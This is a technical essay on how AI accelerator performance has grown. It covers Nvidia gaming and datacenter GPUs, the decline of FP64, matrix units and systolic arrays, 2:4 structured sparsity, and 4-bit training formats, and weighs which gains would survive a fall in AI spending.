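Spending on AI may also have raised the baseline's growth rate. Deep learning took off in 2012, after researchers trained a record-breaking image classifier on two gaming GPUs, and nine of the sample's fifteen years came later. The effect on FP32 was probably small, because gaming was still Nvidia's largest business in the financial year that ended in January 2022, with revenue of $12.5 billion against $10.6 billion for datacenters. AI may even have lowered FP32 growth, because matrix units took up chip space that designers could have given to ordinary circuits.

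### Gaming cards in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's gaming cards have recently fallen far behind the old trend. This table uses list prices and published specifications, without adjusting for inflation.

| Cards and launch years | Peak FP32 (trillion FLOP/s) | List price | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (2022) to RTX 5090 (2025) | 82.6 to 104.8 | $1,599 to $1,999 | 1% |
| RTX 4080 (2022) to RTX 5080 (2025) | 48.7 to 56.3 | $1,199 to $999 | 39% |
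| RTX 4070 (2023) to RTX 5070 (2025) | 29.1 to 30.9 | $599 to $549 | 16% |

At the baseline rate, each pair would have shown a gain of roughly 70 to 90%. The most likely reason for the smaller gains is that both generations use the same 4 nm-class process from TSMC. The RTX 4090 and 5090 both have about 125 million transistors per square millimetre, and the 5090 is faster mainly because its die is bigger.

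Peak FP32 throughput doesn't measure all of the improvement. The RTX 5090 reads memory 78% faster than the RTX 4090, and its matrix units support a new 4-bit format.

List prices also overstate the newer cards' value when shops charge more. At a street price of $2,500, for example, the 5090 would give 19% less FP32 speed per dollar than the 4090 did at its list price. Memory has become more expensive because AI datacenters have bought so much of it. Graphics cards need a lot of memory, so their value for money probably got worse in 2026.

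Gamers now compete with AI companies for memory and factory capacity, so the recent gaming trend is a poor guide to a world without AI demand. If AI spending fell, gamers would have a better chance of getting both, but returning to 33% a year would still require a better manufacturing process.

### 64-bit arithmetic, which AI does not need

Performance on 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) can help test whether better manufacturing alone explains the progress of AI chips. Many simulations of weather or fluids use FP64 because small rounding errors can build up over many repeated calculations. Neural networks work well with far fewer bits. FP64 circuits sit on the same dies as the AI circuits and benefit from the same manufacturing process and memory, so if better manufacturing alone drove progress, FP64 performance should have improved along with AI performance.

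FP64 speed grew more slowly than FP16 speed and then fell. Peak FP64 speed rose by 40% a year on Nvidia's datacenter GPUs with many FP64 circuits, compared with 62% for FP16 across all its datacenter GPUs. On those with few FP64 circuits, which are mostly related to gaming and workstation cards, it rose by 20% a year. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP64 speed per dollar in this second group grew by only 4.9% a year. That is a 1.6-fold gain in ten years, compared with 31-fold for FP16.

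Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can do 67 trillion FP64 operations per second, and Nvidia lists the B200 at about 40 trillion. The B300, from 2025, has so few FP64 circuits that it can do only about 1.2 trillion, less than 2% of the H100's speed. This estimate comes from a comparison with AMD's best chip of that year, the MI355X, which AMD lists at 78.6 trillion and which is 63 times as fast as the B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia gave the space to other number formats because AI does not need FP64's precision.

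Rubin recovers part of the lost FP64 speed. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that a rack with up to 144 Rubin GPUs would deliver 5,000 trillion native FP64 operations per second, or about 35 trillion per GPU. That is roughly half the H100's speed, although in FP8 Rubin is nearly nine times as fast. The FP64 comparison slightly favors the H100, because it needs its matrix units to reach 67 trillion and its ordinary FP64 circuits do about half as much.

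AMD's lead shows that manufacturing did not force this decline, since AMD had access to similar technology and chose to keep fast FP64. AMD calls its next scientific chip, the MI430X, the fastest FP64 GPU ever built, though customers cannot buy one until 2027 (Amir, 2026, *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*).

Scientists can recover some of the lost speed in software. Ozaki schemes split each 64-bit (FP64) number into several shorter ones, multiply the pieces on the fast matrix units and add up the results. In *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC with its MI430X*, Kampman (2026) reports AMD's argument that this suits fewer than 10% of scientific workloads and triples memory use. AMD has a competing chip to sell, which is a reason for some caution about its 10% figure. Where emulation works, scientists lose less performance than peak FP64 speeds suggest.

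Games do not need FP64 either, and the games market pushed it aside before AI did. Scientists have long relied on hardware features that were also useful to a larger market. Epoch AI left FP64 out of its 2022 study because newer GPUs were so much slower at it than at FP32.

The FP64 record is therefore good evidence that a feature can stagnate, or even get worse, when the main customers do not want it. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a fall in AI spending, because FP64 lost space to AI circuits while Nvidia's total budget was growing. If AI demand collapsed, the total budget would shrink, but FP64 could get a larger share of it because the 4-bit circuits would lack a large market.

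### Rubin HPC

On 16 November 2026 Nvidia announced a separate GPU for scientific simulation, Rubin HPC (for high-performance computing), which it expects to release in 2028. The chip will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores (Nvidia's name for its ordinary arithmetic circuits), at least 74% more than the standard Rubin's 28,672, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores*.

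Nvidia is emphasizing data movement as much as arithmetic. Simulations of climate or financial risk often read a few scattered values from a huge dataset, do a short calculation and start again, which leaves much of a GPU waiting for memory. Rubin HPC will have hardware to speed up these scattered reads. AI chips mostly read long, regular blocks of weights, so they would benefit less from it.

It is unclear from the announcement whether Nvidia is reversing its neglect of FP64. *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) noted that the company had not disclosed the chip's FP64 speed, memory, power or price. More CUDA cores do not guarantee higher FP64 speed, because Nvidia can vary the number of FP64 circuits separately.

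Rubin HPC also depends partly on AI demand. It belongs to the same Vera Rubin platform as the AI chips and will use the next generation of NVLink, which Nvidia developed to connect its GPUs. Nvidia justifies the chip partly by arguing that AI agents will propose many new materials and molecules, which will need to be simulated before anyone pays for an experiment. A fall in AI spending would weaken that argument, although laboratories would still need to run climate models and engineering simulations. The H100 will be six years old when the chip arrives in 2028, and so far no later Nvidia GPU has beaten the H100's peak FP64 speed.

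## Tensor Cores and structured sparsity

Two of the four factors in Dally's account of the 1,000-fold gain come from the way the chip multiplies matrices. He credits matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, with a factor of 12.5 and structured sparsity with a factor of 2. Matrix units delivered roughly that gain, but most of it came from a saving designers can make only once. Sparsity doubled the peak performance figures on the specification sheet, but few AI companies have seen much of that gain in practice.

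### How a matrix unit saves energy

An ordinary GPU instruction does one multiply-accumulate, and the chip has to fetch and decode the instruction and fetch the numbers before each one. With a matrix unit, the chip does this once for a whole block of multiplications.

Each Tensor Core in Nvidia's V100 (2017) multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers and adds the result to a third 4 × 4 matrix. Each of the 16 entries in the product is a sum of four products, so the operation takes 64 multiply-accumulates, which the Tensor Core completes in one clock cycle. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025) reports that Nvidia added Tensor Cores to the V100 only a few months before finishing the design.

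Dally (2021) estimated in *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators* that the preparations for each instruction use about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and compared this with the energy used by the arithmetic.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 2,000% |
| FP16 four-element dot product | 8 | 6 | 500% |
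| FP16 matrix multiply | 128 | 110 | 22% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiply | – | 160 | 16% |

(Dividing 30 by 110 gives 27%, not 22%. Dally may have divided by the total energy in the last two rows, which gives 21% and 16%. The difference is too small to matter here.)

The chip uses 21 units of energy for every unit that goes into arithmetic when it runs single multiply-adds, but only 1.22 when it runs the FP16 matrix instruction, a 17-fold reduction.

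Reducing the overhead further would save little energy. Eliminating it entirely would cut energy use by 18%, from 1.22 units to 1, or by 14% for the 8-bit instruction. Doubling the width of the instructions would save at most 7 to 9%, and doubling it again would save about half that.

The H100's largest FP16 matrix instruction performs 64 × 256 × 16 multiply-accumulates, about 4,000 times as many as the instruction in Dally's table. Dally's energy figures are for a 45 nm process, so they don't apply exactly to current chips, but fetching and decoding instructions must now use almost no energy per operation.

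### Systolic arrays

Larger matrix units also save energy by reading each number less often. In figures Dally presented in 2022, an FP16 multiplication and addition together take 1.5 picojoules, while reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory takes 5 picojoules. Reading one 16-bit number therefore takes around 2.5 picojoules, more than the arithmetic.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-accumulates but only 2n² input numbers, so the chip can read each number once and use it n times. Reading the inputs uses about 5/n picojoules per multiply-accumulate, or about 1.25 for a 4 × 4 unit and 0.3 for a 16 × 16 unit.

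Google's TPUs take this much further with a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Each cell holds one weight. In a 2 × 2 array with inputs x₁ and x₂, the calculation runs like this:

1. x₁ enters the top left cell, which multiplies it by its weight, w₁₁.
2. The product moves down to the bottom left cell, where x₂ arrives at the same moment. The cell adds x₂w₂₁, which completes the first output. Meanwhile x₁ has moved right, and the top right cell multiplies it by w₁₂.
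3. That product moves down too. x₂ has also moved right, so the bottom right cell adds x₂w₂₂ and completes the second output.

The next pair of inputs follows one tick behind, so once the array is full, every cell works on every tick. Only the cells at the edges exchange data with memory, so a 256 × 256 array reads only 256 new inputs per tick while doing 65,536 multiply-accumulates.

Nvidia's designs have moved in the same direction. According to Patel and Chen, Blackwell's Tensor Cores can hold one matrix in place and reuse it, as a TPU does, and two neighbouring processing blocks can share a matrix so that each loads only half of it. But larger units waste more of their arithmetic on small matrices, as TPUs do when they run gpt-oss-120B.

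### Rubin's longer inner dimension

Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix produces M × N results, each a sum of K products. K is called the inner dimension. A Tensor Core works through it in steps, adding a few products to each running total at a time. On Rubin, Nvidia doubled the number of products added to each total per step in the 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so a multiplication that took four steps on Blackwell takes two.

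The longer step halves how often the chip reads and writes the running totals. It does not increase input reuse, because the unit also needs twice as many inputs per clock cycle.

Extending K also suits the way companies run large models. They often split each layer across many GPUs, so each GPU computes a smaller M-by-N block of results, while the sums, whose length is K, can stay as long as before. A unit with a larger M or N might then be partly empty, which NVIDIA gives as a reason for the change.

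The doubled speed still requires more multipliers, which take up die area. In Dally's 45 nm figures, an 8-bit integer multiplier occupies 282 square micrometres and an FP16 multiplier 1,640, which may be why Nvidia did not also double the FP16 units. Adding more multipliers will therefore depend on denser transistors, larger dies or still shorter number formats.

Early measurements of Rubin cannot isolate the effect of the wider units. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared results the cloud company CoreWeave got from a pre-production Rubin rack with their own results for the GB300. Rubin generated roughly twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second per user. But it also reads memory 2.8 times as fast, which probably explains much of the gain.

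### How 2:4 sparsity works

Many of a neural network's weights are close to zero and have little effect on its output. Since the A100 in 2020, Nvidia's Tensor Cores have been able to skip half of the weights, provided that at least two in every group of four are zero. Here is a made-up example with eight weights:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.05 | 0.2, −0.7, 0.6, −0.1 |
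| Inputs | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 3 |
| Two largest weights | 0.9, 0.4 | −0.7, 0.6 |
| Their positions | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Matching inputs | 2, 3 | 2, 1 |

Before the model runs, software sets the smaller two weights in each group to zero. It then stores only the remaining four weights, along with a two-bit label for the position of each. In a 16-bit format this takes 72 bits instead of 128. When the model runs, the Tensor Core uses the labels to pick out the matching inputs and does four multiplications instead of eight:

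0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2

With all eight weights the answer would have been 2.1.

With structured sparsity, the Tensor Core does the same number of multiplications per clock cycle, but they cover twice as many of the model's original weights. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, which doubles the peak throughput figure.

The fixed pattern is a compromise. Dally found it "surprisingly difficult" to save energy with sparsity, because handling irregularly placed zeros easily uses up the energy saved on arithmetic. EIE and SCNN, two research chips that skipped zeros wherever they occurred, gave only marginal gains at the system level.

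Blackwell's 4-bit format has a stricter pattern. The chip divides every eight weights into four pairs of neighbouring weights, and two whole pairs must be zero. In the example, keeping the two pairs with the largest weights leaves 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.7, and the answer falls to 0.5. Errors partly cancel out over the thousands of weights in a real layer, but the example shows why this pattern reduces a model's accuracy more than the looser one does.

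### Measured gains from sparse weights

Sparse multiplication is usually less than twice as fast as ordinary multiplication. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports measured speedups of 1.4 to 1.5 times. *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) reports speedups of up to 2 times on a B200 when the chip processed many tokens together. With few tokens, the sparse version was sometimes slower.

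Loss of accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Lee and colleagues applied the 2:4 pattern to the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, without retraining it. The model's average score on four benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and instruction following fell from 71.7 to 60.3 with the best existing method, and to 24.2 and 19.0 with two others. With their own method, which leaves half of each feed-forward layer untouched, the model scored 70.8 and generated text up to 1.2 times as fast as the original.

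AI companies can usually gain more from shorter number formats than from 2:4 sparsity. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) compared the two on Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model that averaged 54.6% on the paper's tests before compression. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 made them a quarter of the size and lowered the score to 53.6%. The 2:4 pattern only halved the number of weights, and the score dropped to 48.6%. The best argument for sparsity is that companies can combine it with short formats. At an eighth of the original size, 4-bit weights with the 2:4 pattern scored 48.0%, well below the original 54.6% but above the 31.8% for 2-bit weights without the pattern.

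Patel and Chen wrote in 2025 that most AI laboratories outside China ignored 2:4 sparsity when running models for customers. Software support has since shrunk. LLM Compressor, an open-source tool for shrinking models, removed its 2:4 formats in version 0.11.0, according to release notes cited in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026). AMD's and Meta's chips support the pattern too, so the weak uptake is not just a problem with Nvidia's hardware.

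### Why training rarely benefits

Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications of about equal size. The forward pass multiplies the inputs by the weights. The backward pass multiplies the errors by the weights to calculate the previous layer's errors. It also multiplies the errors by the inputs to calculate how each weight should change.

Sparse weights speed up only the forward pass. The Tensor Core needs two zeros in every four weights along the dimension it sums over. The backward pass multiplies errors by the transposed weights, so it sums over the other dimension, where the pattern may not hold. For example, if every row of a 4 × 4 block keeps only its first two weights, all the rows fit the pattern, but after transposing, the first two rows are full and the other two are empty. The backward pass also multiplies errors by inputs, and sparse weights can't speed up that step because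 it doesn't use the weights.

If one multiplication in three runs 1.5 times as fast, the whole layer runs only 1.13 times as fast. Doubling the speed of those multiplications would make the layer 1.2 times as fast.

Some researchers work around this by choosing zeros that fit the pattern in both directions, but *TSENOR* (2025) notes that this restriction can hurt accuracy when the groups are as small as four. Mozaffari instead removes additional weights for the backward pass and reports that training runs up to 1.25 times as fast.

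Madhyastha and colleagues also made the activations sparse. Activations are the numbers that pass between layers, and with a suitable design more than 90% of them are already zero. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 30,000 sparse steps and then 30,000 ordinary ones, matched the average benchmark score of a model trained without sparsity. The team calculated the reported 1.35× speed-up from tests of single multiplications rather than by timing the whole run.

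The reported speed-up of 1.39 for a 7-billion-parameter model is harder to believe, because 38,000 of the 48,000 training steps were dense. If fully dense training also takes 48,000 steps, the speed-up could be no more than 1.26, even with sparse steps that took no time.

### Attention scores on Rubin

With Rubin, Nvidia has moved the 2:4 pattern from weights to activations, chiefly in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention first multiplies the query and key matrices to get a score for each earlier token. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. A second multiplication uses the shares to mix the tokens' values, the vectors that carry their information.

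NVIDIA describes a method that computes all the attention scores, then keeps only two of every four. Softmax and the second matrix multiplication use only the remaining scores. The chip selects these scores while the model is running, so the method doesn't require pruning or retraining the model beforehand.

Dropping the two smallest of every four scores hurts accuracy more when the scores are close together. If the scores are 5, 1, 4 and 0, softmax gives the two smallest less than 2% of the total weight, so dropping them hardly matters. If all four are equal, the chip throws away half of the information. Ibarra and colleagues point out that Nvidia has published no accuracy data, and that CoreWeave's early results do not appear to use the feature.

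The feature can also cut the time spent on attention's arithmetic by at most 25%, because the two multiplications are about the same size and only one of them gets faster. When Mozaffari profiled a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on sequences of about 1,000 tokens, attention took 9.6% of the training time, so the feature could save at most 2.4% of the total. Attention's share is much larger with long documents and AI agents, which are the uses Nvidia has in mind. Even then, the feature should help more with reading a long prompt than with writing the answer, because the chip must still fetch all the keys and values from memory for each new token.

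Nvidia's own peak figures are modest about sparsity this time. It raises Rubin's 4-bit peak by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.

### Who else wants matrix units

Gamers have bought graphics cards with Tensor Cores since 2018, when Nvidia introduced Deep Learning Super Sampling (DLSS). With DLSS, the card draws each frame at low resolution and a neural network fills in the missing detail, which takes less work than drawing every pixel. Nvidia's workstation graphics chips also have Tensor Cores, which the company says run 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as FP8. However, the gaming and workstation versions of Blackwell lack the datacenter version's largest matrix instructions and the dedicated memory that feeds them.

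Phones and PCs serve one person at a time and run on limited power, so their makers want small, energy-efficient matrix units. Apple has built one into its phone chips since 2017 for tasks such as face recognition. Microsoft requires its Copilot+ PCs to perform 40 trillion operations per second, about a fiftieth of an H100's 8-bit throughput.

Ozaki schemes let scientists emulate 64-bit floating-point (FP64) arithmetic on matrix units, but the schemes depend on the number formats that AI companies want. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits. If each 8-bit integer holds seven of them, a simple scheme splits every number into eight pieces and needs 36 integer multiplications for each FP64 multiplication. Rubin does only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, compared with about 2,000 trillion on the H100. Integer emulation on Rubin would therefore reach at most 7 trillion FP64 operations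 per second, below the 33 trillion that *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* (Tom's Hardware) lists as the chip's FP64 rate.

FP8 is faster in theory. It holds four significant bits, so the same scheme needs 14 pieces and 105 multiplications. At 17,500 trillion FLOP/s, Rubin could reach about 167 trillion FP64 operations per second, not counting the time to split the numbers and add up the results. That would be five times the listed FP64 rate, but only for the minority of programs that suit emulation.

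### What would continue without datacenter AI

The basic matrix unit would survive a collapse in AI demand. The design work is done, the 17-fold energy saving would last without further work, and gamers and phone buyers would still pay for chips that include the unit. Developing a matrix unit also doesn't require an AI market as large as today's, since Google was already using its first TPU in 2015, when AI was a far smaller business.

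Work on wider units would probably slow down a lot. Rubin's longer inner dimension, which games and phones don't need, is most useful for models that companies split across many GPUs. A halt limited to training would have much less effect, because companies would still want faster chips for running their existing models.

Sparsity depends almost entirely on demand from AI buyers, but at the current level of use, little would be lost if further work on it stopped. Research on sparse weights could continue on a small budget. For example, Lee and colleagues used 128 sample texts to choose which weights to remove from a 32-billion-parameter model, without retraining it.

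## From 32-bit to 4-bit number formats

In Dally's account of Nvidia's gains up to the B200, shorter number formats contributed the most, a factor of 32. AI companies now run many trained models in 4 bits with little loss of quality. Training in 4 bits is harder, and the developers who did it in 2026 gained far less speed than the chips' peak figures suggest.

### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point format stores a number in binary scientific notation. The sign bit shows whether the number is positive or negative, the exponent gives a power of two, and the mantissa gives the digits after a leading 1. The number 6.5 is 1.101 × 2² in binary, so its exponent is 2 and its mantissa is 101. Extra exponent bits widen the range of sizes a format can cover, and extra mantissa bits make the steps between neighbouring numbers finer.

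To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents, which takes little circuitry, and multiplies their digits. Long multiplication of two n-digit binary numbers takes n rows of n digits, so the size of the multiplier circuit grows roughly with n², as Patel (2024) explains in *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles*. Memory has to hold and move every bit, so shortening the format reduces memory traffic only in proportion to its total length.

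| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Multiplier size (digits squared) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 576 | 32 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 121 | 16 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 64 | 16 |
| FP8, finer steps | 1, 4, 3 | 16 | 8 |
| FP8, wider range | 1, 5, 2 | 9 | 8 |
| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 4 |

(The leading 1 counts as a digit, so FP32 has 24.)

Going from FP32 to FP4 shrinks the multiplier 144-fold but storage only eightfold. BF16 uses 16 bits, like FP16, but has the range of FP32, which makes it popular for training.

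With very few bits, the multiplier no longer takes up most of the circuit's area. To add two floating-point numbers, a chip has to shift one of them until the exponents match, then shift and round the result after adding. Patel cites estimates that an FP8 multiply-add circuit takes 40 to 50% more area than one for 8-bit integers, even though its multiplier handles fewer digits. This helps explain why peak speeds rise more slowly than the square rule predicts. The multiplier shrinks fourfold between BF16 and the more precise version of FP8, but the peak speed of Nvidia's GB300 only doubles, from 2,500 to 5,000 trillion FLOP/s.

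### Quantizing a block by hand

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To fit a model's weights to these values, software divides a block of weights by a shared scale and rounds the results, a step called quantization. The chip multiplies the scale back in later.

MXFP4, an industry standard from the Open Compute Project, has one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, and the scale must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 has one scale for every 16 numbers and stores it in FP8, so the scale can also fall between powers of two. NVFP4 also has a single FP32 scale for the whole grid of numbers, because FP8 scales alone cover too narrow a range.

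Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.9. The ideal NVFP4 scale would map this weight to 6, which gives 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15. The scale is stored in FP8, so NVFP4 uses the nearest FP8 number, 0.15625. Dividing the weights by this stored scale, rounding them and multiplying by it again gives the values the chip effectively uses. The table shows seven of the 16 weights and leaves out the FP32 scale.

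| Weight | Weight ÷ 0.15625 | Nearest FP4 value | NVFP4 result | MXFP4 result | NVFP4 result with a 9 in the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| −0.7 | −4.48 | −4 | −0.63 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.6 | 3.84 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 2.56 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.64 | −0.5 | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

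With MXFP4, the scale must round up to 0.25, the next power of two. The largest weight then becomes 3.6, so the value 6 is never used in the block. The rounding errors of these seven weights add up to 0.40 in MXFP4 and 0.29 in NVFP4.

NVFP4 stores sixteen 4-bit numbers with one 8-bit scale, which takes 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per value. MXFP4 shares each 8-bit scale among 32 numbers, so it takes 4.25 bits per value. Dally described a 5 nm test chip for 4-bit integers on which support for block scales added only 0.8% to energy use.

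Storing weights in a 4-bit format saves a lot of memory. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, a model with 1 trillion parameters, comes in BF16 and NVFP4 versions, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. In BF16, its weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, nearly the whole memory of seven Rubin GPUs. At NVFP4's 4.5 bits per weight, they would fit on two.

### What breaks in training, and the repairs

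The last column of the table shows the effect of an outlier. If another weight in the block is 9, the scale rises to 1.5, the three smallest weights round to zero, and the four largest round to the same magnitude.

A Hadamard transform spreads an outlier over its neighbours. It multiplies the numbers by a matrix H, whose positive and negative entries are all the same size, and turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Transforming two matrices A and B leaves their product unchanged, because (AH)(HᵀB) = AB, where Hᵀ is the transpose of H. The transform can also create an outlier by turning (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0), so software first flips some signs at random. If one of the 4s is made negative, all four results still have size 4.

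Rounding causes another problem when it always errs in the same direction. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the change. If a thousand scaled gradients each equal 0.1, rounding to the nearest FP4 value turns them all into 0, so they add up to 0 instead of 100. Stochastic rounding turns each into 0.5 with a probability of 20% and into 0 otherwise, so the rounded values average about 0.1.

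Stochastic rounding makes the typical error on a single number larger. That matters less for gradients because, as Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* explains, the software averages them over many tokens and random errors mostly cancel. Used elsewhere it does harm. Nvidia tried it on the weights and activations of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.)

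Small changes can also vanish when the software adds them to a much larger number. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing, however often the software does it. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 and make a new 4-bit copy from it at each step.

When a master weight sits near the boundary between two FP4 values, its 4-bit copy may jump back and forth while the master weight barely moves. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD (2026) look for weights whose copies have moved more than four times as far as the originals over 200 steps, and reset those originals to their rounded values. In a model with 20 billion parameters, the reset lowered the loss from 3.3418 to 3.3350, compared with 3.3283 in BF16, and cut the extra steps needed to reach a target loss from 20% to 5%. The team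 simulated 4-bit training on chips without 4-bit circuits, so the results don't measure speed.

The simplest and most important fix for 4-bit training is to keep some layers in higher precision. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia found that training diverged when all linear layers were in 4 bits. It recommends keeping about 15% of them in higher precision, mostly at the end of the network. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, keeping the last four blocks of layers in higher precision prevented the divergence, but doing the same for the first four did not. Nvidia also uses one scale factor for each 16 × 16 square of weights, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights even though the backward pass transposes the weight matrix.

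*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much each repair helps. With all of them, plus an extra correction for outliers, the loss was 0.588% above BF16. Removing one repair at a time widened the gap to 0.911% without the protected final layers, 0.745% without the square blocks, 0.729% without the Hadamard transform and 0.662% without stochastic rounding.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to Nemotron 3 Ultra

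The previous change, from 16-bit to 8-bit formats, went well. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens with most of the arithmetic in FP8. In DeepSeek's earlier trials on smaller models, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16.

Nvidia's first long 4-bit training run, in 2025, matched its baseline less closely. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and again in FP8 as the baseline. The gap in loss was below 1% for most of the run and slightly above 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding tests, the 4-bit model scored 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%.

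The matching MMLU-Pro scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models three times with the same recipe. MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6 to 10% between runs, while the loss varied by less than 0.1%. A 1.5% gap in loss is therefore real, even where the test scores don't show it.

The same team combined the best parts of several academic and industrial recipes and tested the result on two Nvidia models. One is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The largest models of 2026 are also of this type.

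| 4-bit run | Parameters, in billions (used per token) | Tokens, in trillions | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 (12) | 10 | 1.5% above FP8 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, Nemotron-H | 8 (8) | 1 | under 1.2% above BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, Nemotron 3 Nano | 32 (3) | 1 | under 0.81% above BF16 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 (55) | 20 | under 0.4% above BF16 |

Nvidia measured the last gap differently because a second full run of that size would have been very expensive. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained the copies in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. The copies started from weights trained in 4-bit, so they may not have reached the loss of a model trained in BF16 throughout, and the true gap could be larger than 0.4%.

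Thinking Machines Lab was more cautious with Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The lab used NVFP4 only in the forward pass of the expert layers. The backward pass ran in MXFP8, an 8-bit format with block scales.

### Small gains in training speed

On the GB300, NVFP4 arithmetic is three times as fast as MXFP8 and six times as fast as BF16. Thinking Machines Lab's largest pretraining jobs ran 8% faster with NVFP4 than with MXFP8 alone. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a gain of about 20% over BF16 for a 4-billion-parameter model.

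Most of the difference comes from work that 4-bit arithmetic does not speed up, such as attention, communication between chips, updating the master weights and the quantization itself. If the 4-bit multiplications in Dory had run four times as fast as in BF16, a 20% gain would mean that those multiplications had taken only 22% of the original training time. They probably took a larger share and ran well below peak speed.

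Even a 20% gain is worth having only if the model learns as much from each token. Nvidia compared its two 4-bit formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. The final loss was 2.5% above BF16's with MXFP4 and 1.5% above it with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

At that rate, closing a gap of 1.5% would take almost 60% more tokens, much more than a 20% gain in speed can offset. Closing a gap of 0.34%, the largest that Nvidia measured at the end of a branch of Nemotron 3 Ultra, would take about 11% more. The rate comes from a single model and would differ for others, but it suggests that 4-bit training only recently became worthwhile and that its net benefit is still small.

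Developers can narrow the gap by finishing training in higher precision. Nvidia cut the 12-billion-parameter model's gap from 1.5% to 0.5% by running the forward pass in BF16 for the last 18% of training, about 6% of the total computation. Dory's developers switched to BF16 after 4.5 trillion of a planned 6 trillion tokens.

### Do small tests predict large runs?

If researchers can validate a new training format only with a frontier-scale run, then halting frontier training would stop the development of new training formats. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from small runs.

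The best-known attempt to predict the effect of lower precision is *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues. They fitted a formula to 465 training runs and found that lowering precision acts like removing parameters, by an amount the formula can estimate. They put the compute-optimal training precision at around 7 or 8 bits. Similar work led to Quartet, a 2025 method for training in MXFP4, and to a more optimistic conclusion about 4 bits. Agrusa and colleagues describe Quartet's central idea as two separate penalties: rounding in the forward pass makes the parameters less effective, and bias in the backward pass makes the data less effective.

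Kumar's largest test model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 26 billion tokens. Other academic work has been on a similar scale or smaller. *TetraJet-v2* (2025), which introduced the method that AMD adapted for jumping weights, used models of 70 to 370 million parameters and at most 212 billion tokens.

AMD's comparison covered about 2 billion tokens, so its ranking of methods could easily change in a longer run. When Agrusa and colleagues compared recipes on Nemotron 3 Nano, the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Their 8-billion-parameter model, with every layer in 4 bits, trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged, although earlier tests of a close variant of this setup on small models had shown no need to keep any layers in higher precision.

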